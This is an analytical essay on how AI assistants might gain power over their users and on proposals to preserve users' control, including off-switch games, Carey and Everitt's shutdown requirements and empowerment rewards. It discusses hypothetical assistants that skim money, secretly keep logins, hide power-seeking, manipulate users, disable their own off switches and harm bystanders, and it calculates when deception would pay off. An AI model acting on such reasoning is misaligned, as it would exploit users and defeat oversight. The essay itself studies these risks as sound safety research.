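An assistant may learn to take power without working out that power is useful. In an essay on intrinsic power-seeking, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that people will train agents to finish tasks reliably, and that many tasks involve gaining some power, such as a budget or more computing time. Training will then reinforce the steps that gain power along with the rest of the work. The agent could develop a habit of gaining power for its own sake. It might reserve slightly more computing time than an experiment needs "just in case", or skim a little of its user's money into its own wallet.

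The essay compares influence-seeking to the flattery that models learn when they are trained on approval. The argument does not depend on the model having a secret plan.

Ordinary feedback may not stop an agent from seeking influence, because users often want it to gain power for the job. An agent that obtains a budget to serve the translator can take the same steps as one that obtains it for itself, so rewarding the finished task or approving each step strengthens whichever motive the agent had. TurnTrout hopes that developers can instead base feedback on the model's internal activity. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that punishing visible power-seeking could teach a system to seek power discreetly, since power still helps it get rewarded results.

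The version on TurnTrout's own site concludes that such an AI "likely" seeks power for itself, while the version on the Alignment Forum says only that there is "a decent chance". A commenter there, gwern, doubted that the idea differs from ordinary instrumental convergence. But instrumental convergence predicts power-seeking where power is useful, while an AI that seeks power out of habit should also do so where it is useless. A developer could test this by offering an agent spare permissions that can't help with its task and counting how many it accepts.

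The main objection is that training can also teach restraint. Thorstad points out that the standard examples of AI systems learning bad goals mostly come from simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open. Language models understand what people mean much better. Thorstad told GPT-4o, which was far from the best model even then, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The AuthorizationBench results also support this objection, since the agents that overstepped more often did not finish more tasks.

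A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence, though. In Pochampally's experiments, models asked for permission less often when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. Giving everyone cancer is also obviously wrong, while keeping a login after paying a bill is a much easier mistake to make and far easier to justify.

Carlsmith describes the conditions an agent must meet before it might seek power. It must be able to make plans and carry them out, understand what power could do for it, and actually consider taking some. It must also care about the consequences of its actions over a long enough time. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that meet roughly these conditions, because a good personal assistant needs most of the same abilities. Whether taking power would then be worthwhile for the agent is much less clear, and Carlsmith admits to having left this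 too vague in earlier work. The answer depends on how satisfied the agent is with behaving well, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes failing.

Suppose honest service is worth 10 to the translator's assistant. Secretly keeping her bank login would raise this to 12, but if she finds out, she will dismiss the assistant and the value will fall to 0. Keeping the login therefore has the higher expected value only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. If the assistant also counts deceiving her as a loss of 1, the chance has to be below one in twelve. A developer can discourage the deception by making honest service more rewarding, teaching the assistant to dislike deception, or making discovery more likely, and none of these has to work perfectly on its own.

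Carlsmith notes that the calculation becomes simpler, and more worrying, for an AI so capable that it could easily take over the world by many routes. It could ignore the risk of failure and choose the route it disliked least. A user who never checks her assistant's work puts it in a similar position on a small scale, because it is very unlikely to be caught. Reliance therefore removes one of the main restraints on an assistant that weighs its options. Such restraints would have less effect on the habit TurnTrout describes, which involves no weighing of options.

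### Charging for influence

Many ways of scoring an assistant leave out the user's loss of control. If the score depends only on whether a bill is paid, an assistant that keeps the user's login scores the same as one that doesn't. Oberman's reliance model has the same gap, since its score includes no penalty for making the user dependent.

One reply is that an assistant that takes away a person's control isn't helping them. If the translator cares about running her own life, the objective of an assistant that served her interests would already include a penalty for her loss of control. That seems right about what "help" should mean. But this definition doesn't specify what a developer should measure, and an assistant trained on ratings won't learn it just because we define the word that way.

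Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the idea precise for one important kind of control, the ability to switch a system off. They require three things of the agent:

- **Obedience.** It always shuts down when the person tells it to.
- **Vigilance.** It leaves her able and disposed to give that order whenever, given what she knows, stopping would be better for her than continuing.
- **Caution.** She can shut it down without ending up below some neutral level of well-being.

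Caution is included because an assistant could obey the translator perfectly and tell her everything, yet still make itself so indispensable that she would never sensibly dismiss it. For example, if it has let her bookkeeping get into a state that only it understands, she can still switch it off, but doing so would do her too much harm.

The main theorem concerns changes in the user's wishes that leave her as vigilant as before. An agent is sure to leave her no worse off than if she had shut it down, under every such change, if and only if it is obedient and keeps her vigilant. This supports the view that control matters for reasons beyond getting good results today.

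An agent can also get the right result without leaving its user in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the opposite of the order she should give, and then does the opposite of what she says. It shuts down whenever that is best for her, so a developer who scored only the outcomes would find nothing wrong. But if she came to want simply to be obeyed, it would fail her, and in their example she would get −1 when shutting it down would have given her 0.

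Carey and Everitt propose that developers should maximise the assistant's ordinary reward subject to all three requirements. This is stricter than a penalty, which enough extra help could outweigh. Vigilance and caution are hard to specify because both depend on what is really good for the user. A developer who knew that exactly could build an assistant to pursue it directly and would have much less need for her instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her or penalising effects that are large or hard to reverse. Obedience is easier to specify because it doesn't depend on her values, although someone still has to define what "off" means for an agent that has passed its work to others.

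Another method, causal indifference, removes the agent's reward for influencing the user. The agent prepares for both possible orders, "stop" and "carry on", but chooses its plan as if its actions could not affect which one she gives. It then gains nothing by talking her out of stopping it, but it also gains nothing by telling her what she needs to know to decide well, so it may leave her badly informed.

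Even an assistant that met all three requirements could manipulate the user about other things. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, since the good outweighs the harm. Developers would need to discourage this kind of influence separately, perhaps by rewarding the assistant for increasing the user's own power. Still, the premise that nothing penalizes influence describes how developers often train assistants now, and they could change that.

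### The off-switch game

A stronger argument for the separable view does not depend on penalizing influence. An assistant that aims to do what its user wants, but is uncertain what that is, does better by leaving the decision to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a robot that can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

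Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to accept a rush job on the translator's behalf. The job is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the assistant accepts without asking, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to her on average. If it asks and she always judges correctly, she turns down the bad jobs, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking gains 4 on average, so the assistant has a reason to ask even without any special respect for her authority.

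The general theorem is that waiting is never worse for the robot if the human chooses rationally, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. It is related to Good's theorem about free information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive. The result depends on the robot treating her choice as evidence. If it believed that her use of the off switch had nothing to do with whether the action was good, it could always do at least as well by acting or switching itself off as by waiting.

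People make mistakes, of course. If the translator gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the job is good or bad, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The value of asking falls to 2, the value of acting alone, when e reaches 40%, because she is then wrong as often as the assistant would be. More generally, if the assistant thinks the job is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10e. The assistant should therefore ask whenever e is below 1 − p, which means whenever she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

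### As the assistant grows more certain

The same formulas show what happens as the assistant gets to know her.

| Chance that the job is good | Acting alone | Asking a perfect judge | Gain from asking | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

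As the assistant becomes more certain, it gains less from asking. The gain never turns negative with a perfect judge, but it does with a real person, who makes mistakes. At 99% certainty, an assistant that shares all of the translator's goals will bypass her if she is wrong more than one time in a hundred. Interruptions lower the level of certainty at which it stops asking. If each question reduces the value she gets by 0.5, the assistant should stop asking even a perfect judge once it is more than 95% sure.

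Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and when her choices respond to what the action is worth. It has less reason when it already expects the action to be very good or very bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a version where the human first communicates her preferences. If she isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain.

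A single answer can make an assistant confident enough to stop asking. Suppose the translator errs 10% of the time and approves one rush job from a regular client. The assistant's estimate of the probability that such jobs are good for her rises from 60% to about 93%. If an identical offer arrives and nothing else has changed, the assistant should accept without asking, because its 7% chance of being wrong is now lower than her 10%. Even if it asked and she said no, it would treat her refusal as a probable mistake, because its estimate would only fall back to 60%, which still favours accepting.

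We would sometimes want a machine to behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the translator is an adult, and she may have said no because her exam has moved. An assistant that treats her wishes as fixed will be slow to notice such a change. Even an assistant that knew her wishes perfectly would have a reason to ask when she might know something it doesn't, so developers should keep it uncertain about her circumstances as well as her goals.

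Developers could make the assistant less sure of itself, but it would be less useful. If it is right 99% of the time, as it believes, it gets 9.8 on average by acting alone and 8.9 by asking a person who errs 10% of the time. If it believes 99% but is right only 80% of the time, acting alone gets 6 and asking gets 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find in simulations that the robot does best when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its performance more when it has more actions to choose from. The user's control then depends on whether the assistant judges its own reliability correctly, which is hard for her to check. An overconfident assistant will also ignore the corrections that could have shown it was wrong.

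The assistant has more reason to ask the translator when the stakes are higher. If she would lose 100 from a bad job instead of 10, an assistant that is 99% sure should still ask her unless she errs more than about 9% of the time. The argument for deference is therefore strongest for rare, serious decisions and weakest for small, familiar ones. People delegate in roughly this way, though many small decisions can still add up to a large change in someone's life.

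The model also leaves out other ways to learn what the human wants, since her response is the robot's only new evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. An assistant with years of the translator's email has such a source. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses that a robot cannot always trust the human to be rational.

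A developer could respond by making it impossible for the assistant to act without her approval. She would then make the final decision, but the assistant would still have an incentive to influence her when it asks for approval. Suppose the assistant is correctly 90% sure that a job is good, and she errs 30% of the time. Leaving the decision to her is worth 6, while getting her to say yes every time would be worth 8. An assistant that can't overrule her can therefore still gain 2 by persuading her, even though it shares her goal. Carey and Everitt's vigilance requirement would forbid this, because she would no longer refuse the bad jobs. The off-switch game doesn't forbid it, since it takes her judgment as given.

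## Rewarding assistants for increasing the user's own power

If an assistant gains influence over its user because influence increases its reward, a developer could reward it for how much the user is able to do instead of for paid bills or high ratings. The assistant would then lose reward whenever it took control away from her. It also wouldn't have to guess what she wants, because someone who can bring about many different outcomes can usually bring about the one she prefers.

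### Measuring power in bits

The most common measure of this kind is empowerment, which the researchers Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens later. For a state s, the formula is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is what she does over the next few steps, S′ is the state at the end of them, and p(a) is the probability with which she chooses each course of action. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing her actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about the result:

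I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log₂ n when n outcomes are equally likely. Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on what she could do, not on what she actually does.

Suppose a woman can reach any of eight rooms in a building and always arrives where she meant to go. If she picks at random, learning her choice removes all 3 bits of an observer's uncertainty about where she will be (log₂ 8 = 3), so her empowerment is 3 bits. With four rooms it is 2 bits, and if someone locks her in one room it is 0. Empowerment also depends on reliability. If she has two rooms and a lift that takes her to the wrong one 10% of the time, her empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

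The maximum is hard to compute in a realistic world, so researchers often measure the information under the person's actual behaviour instead, which they call effective empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) stresses the difference between this and the original measure, potential empowerment. A woman who could go to eight rooms but always goes to the kitchen has 3 bits of potential empowerment and no effective empowerment. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment could raise its score by disrupting her habits, without giving her access to any new rooms.

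### From moving blocks to writing code

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added a person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human

The weight c sets how much the user's empowerment counts. In the simplest test, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but wasn't given her goal. The test compared this assistant with ones that tried to infer her goal from her movements.

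| What the assistant does | She reaches her goal | Average steps when she does |
|---|---|---|
| Infers her goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers her goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred the user's goal failed when they moved a block onto it. She then waited beside the block, which gave them no new evidence about what she wanted, so they never moved it away. Increasing her empowerment avoided this mistake, but she needed about twice as many steps. The method is therefore useful when the assistant has little idea what she wants, but it wastes steps if the assistant already knows.

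Du and colleagues also had 20 people try to land a spacecraft in a difficult game, with a copilot program that could change their commands but couldn't see the landing site. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also earned reward for empowerment, mostly by keeping the craft stable. To save computing time, the researchers estimated empowerment crudely, by how widely the craft's final positions varied in ten random simulations.

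When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft that hasn't landed can still land in many places. A translator's assistant could fail in the same way by discouraging her from enrolling in a degree, because choosing one programme rules out the others.

In 2024 Myers and colleagues developed a way to estimate effective empowerment in larger environments. A neural network learns to distinguish the future that followed a person's action from futures that didn't. The more easily it can match actions to futures, the more those actions must have shaped what happened. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) write that the tests still mostly used grids and simple video games. They then applied the idea to language models that suggest code.

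Ellis and colleagues reason that a programmer who types a line anyone could have predicted isn't really making a choice, so the assistant should type it for her and stop where her next decision begins. To find that point, they took half-written programs and used a language model to estimate the probability of each longer stretch of the real continuation. They trained the assistant to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97% and 95%, and the fifth has 40%. Together, the first four have a probability of 89%, and adding the fifth lowers it to 36%, so with a threshold of 80% the assistant learns to stop after four.

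In simulations where another language model played the programmer, it solved more than twice as many problems with the trained version of one small assistant as with the strongest alternative. Eighteen people then tried a trained assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained one more. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and people accepted 8.1% of them, while the untrained one made 333 and people accepted 6.2%. Each person therefore accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one, so most people preferred the assistant that wrote less of their code.

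This modestly supports the separable view. The study was small, used competition-style problems and didn't include an assistant trained in some other way to stop when unsure, which people might have liked just as much. The method is also only loosely linked to empowerment, since it relies on what Ellis and colleagues call a rough approximation and covers only the programmer's next piece of text. It doesn't measure how well she could program without the assistant.

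The effect also depends heavily on whose actions go into the formula. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment would produce a general power-seeking agent. Some research already applies the measure to agents themselves. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to reach states from which they can strongly influence the future, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) treats an agent's own empowerment as a sign of its ability. In practice, the user's empowerment and the assistant's can be hard to separate. Du and colleagues note that player and copilot shared one spacecraft, so their empowerment was coupled. The same would be true of an assistant that sends email from the translator's account.

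### The keyholder and the teacher

Suppose a user in a building with eight rooms could have one of two assistants, a keyholder or a teacher. The keyholder has every key and opens any door she asks it to, but she can reach only two rooms without it. The teacher has no keys but has shown her how to open six of the doors herself.

| | Assistant present | Assistant absent |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholder | 8 rooms, 3 bits | 2 rooms, 1 bit |
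| Teacher | 6 rooms, about 2.6 bits | 6 rooms, about 2.6 bits |

The keyholder scores higher than the teacher if we measure the user's empowerment with the assistant present, but lower if we measure it without the assistant. A developer who collects data only during ordinary use will therefore rate the keyholder higher. User ratings have a similar bias, because people give them while they still have the assistant. Sharma and colleagues warn that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine long-term empowerment.

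One compromise is to average the user's power over the times when the assistant is available and the times when it isn't. If it is available a share q of the time, the keyholder gives her an average of 3q + (1 − q) bits, which beats the teacher when q is above 79%. If we average the number of rooms instead, the keyholder wins when q is above 67%. Measuring in bits favours the teacher more because it gives extra weight to losing options when few are left. When q is between 67% and 79%, the choice of unit can therefore decide which assistant a developer builds.

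An assistant could also teach her to open six doors and keep the keys to the other two. She could then enter eight rooms with the assistant and six without it. If we count only the rooms she can enter while the assistant is present, it scores the same as the plain keyholder, so it gets no extra reward for teaching her. Giving any weight to the rooms she can enter without it would reward the teaching.

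If the assistant might refuse to help, measuring the user's power without it is more accurate, because she can guarantee reaching at most two rooms even while the keyholder is there. If she could hire another keyholder the next morning, that measure exaggerates her loss, and it would be fairer to measure what she could reach with a replacement. The choice also depends on what the rooms stand for. A translator may be glad to leave her bookkeeping to an assistant permanently, and she could endorse that on reflection, but she needs to be able to translate without the assistant to judge its drafts. She should probably want the measure without the assistant for anything she couldn't do without for a week, and the measure with it for the rest.

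### Counting goals instead of information

A person can have high empowerment and still be unable to get what she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) discusses an earlier observation that scrambling the keys of a control interface leaves the information between commands and results unchanged. If someone shuffled the labels on the buttons of a lift with eight floors, each button would still lead to one definite floor. A passenger's empowerment would still be 3 bits, but she would reach the floor she wanted only about one time in eight.

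Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count attainable goals instead. Their measure of a person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum covers every goal g she might have, and V(g) is her probability of attaining g if she tried. Here ζ (zeta) is 2, so a few reliable goals count for more than many unreliable ones. If she can attain eight goals for certain, W is 3 bits, the same as empowerment. With the swapped labels, W is log₂(8 × 1/64), or −3 bits.

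The assistant, which Heitzig and Potham call a robot, adds up this power across future time and maximises it "softly", meaning that it usually takes the actions that score best but sometimes takes others. They expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, which a robot that maximised it completely might sacrifice. In a small test, a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

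In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the robot asks a person to confirm her orders because she sometimes makes mistakes. It never forms a belief about what she wants, so, unlike the assistant in the off-switch game, it can't become too certain of her preferences to ask. In one example, a patient person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. Acting on her first order gives a score of 0.89 for each goal, asking her to confirm once raises it to 0.96, and asking twice lowers it slightly because of the delay. An assistant that had known her for ten years would still ask once, provided she still made as many mistakes.

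The robot can still follow instructions, because a person who knows that it will obey can attain more goals. It would be worse at helping unprompted, since it treats the translator's degree as one of thousands of things she might want. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gives more weight to goals she seems to have. That would improve its help but could bring back the overconfidence.

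### Side effects of maximising a person's power

An assistant that maximises this measure may limit a person's choices to increase her power. Suppose each option on a menu meets a different goal, and she chooses by the Boltzmann rule, which makes mistakes more likely as β falls. The measure is highest when the menu has (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or about six when β and ζ are both 2. An assistant maximising plain empowerment would offer as many as possible. Six may well suit her better, but the assistant decides which options she gets.

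It is much stricter about choices she can't reverse. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. If she has 100 attainable goals and the robot gives weight to the distant future, it hands over the pill only if her chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to withholding the pill then. But leaving a profession or selling a house also closes off many options, and the same reasoning could make an assistant obstruct an adult who had good reasons to do either.

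The robot may also deceive people. Suppose two people each decide whether to insist or give way. If both give way, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining her goal. If only one insists, she is certain to attain hers and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both insist, each has a 1/6 chance. With accurate expectations, one will insist and the other will give way. The robot can score higher by convincing each that the other will insist, since both then give way. Heitzig and Potham say the higher total might justify this, and elsewhere suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people. The penalty seems better, because the example ends after one round and so omits what happens when the two discover the deception and stop trusting the robot.

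A robot can unintentionally gain more power than the person it serves. Even if it does research and reports everything it finds, some findings may make sense only to the robot.

The most worrying side effect is that the robot may prevent people from switching it off. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually leaves the pause button working, because being able to pause it is a form of power, but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would end its help for good. In an example from the 2026 paper, a person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button on only if her chance of pressing it at each step is below about one in eleven. A larger gap between the two power values lowers that threshold.

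This gives a user another reason to prefer the teacher. Under this objective, a keyholder has a strong reason to resist a pause, because she can do much less while it is paused. An assistant has no such reason if she can do just as much without it. Measuring her power only while the assistant is present would therefore encourage the dependence that makes the assistant harder to stop.

Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to have the robot plan as though it might break down at any step. We can estimate how likely a breakdown must be for teaching to score higher. Suppose each step is a day, a breakdown is permanent, and we compare average bits, discounting later days by γ. At γ = 0.99, the chance of a breakdown must exceed about 0.26% a day, which is 62% over a year and much too pessimistic for most products. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is 0.026% a day, or about 9% a year. Patience therefore favours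 teaching here, whereas in Oberman's model it made building dependence worthwhile for an assistant. The estimate leaves out the time lessons take, so the real thresholds would be somewhat higher.

An assistant could break down, or a company could turn it against its users. To guard against the second danger, Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot plan for a small chance of becoming corrupt, after which any power it had given people would count against it. They have not yet tested either remedy with real users.

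### Effects on other people

Increasing one person's power can reduce someone else's. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander to the kind of grid that Du and colleagues used. The user and the bystander weren't competing, since each earned a separate reward and both could stand on the same goal at once. The assistant freed the user from a corner by pushing a box to where it blocked the bystander's only way out, though stepping aside would have helped the user just as much.

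The same thing happened with four measures of the user's influence or choices. Yang and colleagues then moved the goals and the key to make 110 versions of the grid, and the assistant that maximised empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so more often as training went on.

Yang and colleagues deliberately put a narrow passage in every one of these grids, so 106 out of 110 can't be used to estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders in ordinary life. But daily life has many similar bottlenecks, such as appointment slots and waiting lists, including the gym waiting list from which the agent removed a stranger.

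Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander gained in about half of the 106 versions and saw no significant change in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only her. This is not surprising, because maximising the sum doesn't favour the user. A total of 4 bits counts the same whether the user has 3 and the bystander 1 or the other way round.

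Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with less power instead of simply adding up everyone's power. Taking away someone's last choice between two options therefore outweighs any gain to another person who already has such a choice. This protects bystanders from the worst losses, but it still makes the assistant serve everyone it can affect.

For a personal assistant, power may work better as a limit. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that pursues its current user's actual goals but may take only actions that don't lower people's combined power in the long run. They warn that such a limit can be impossible to satisfy. A developer could also apply the limit to each person separately, so that the translator's gain couldn't offset a stranger's loss, and could measure the power she would have without the assistant. In the blocked passage,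 that limit wouldn't have disadvantaged the user, because stepping aside helped her just as much. It would disadvantage her if she and a stranger both wanted the last place in a class, since the assistant could apply for the place but couldn't push the stranger off the list.
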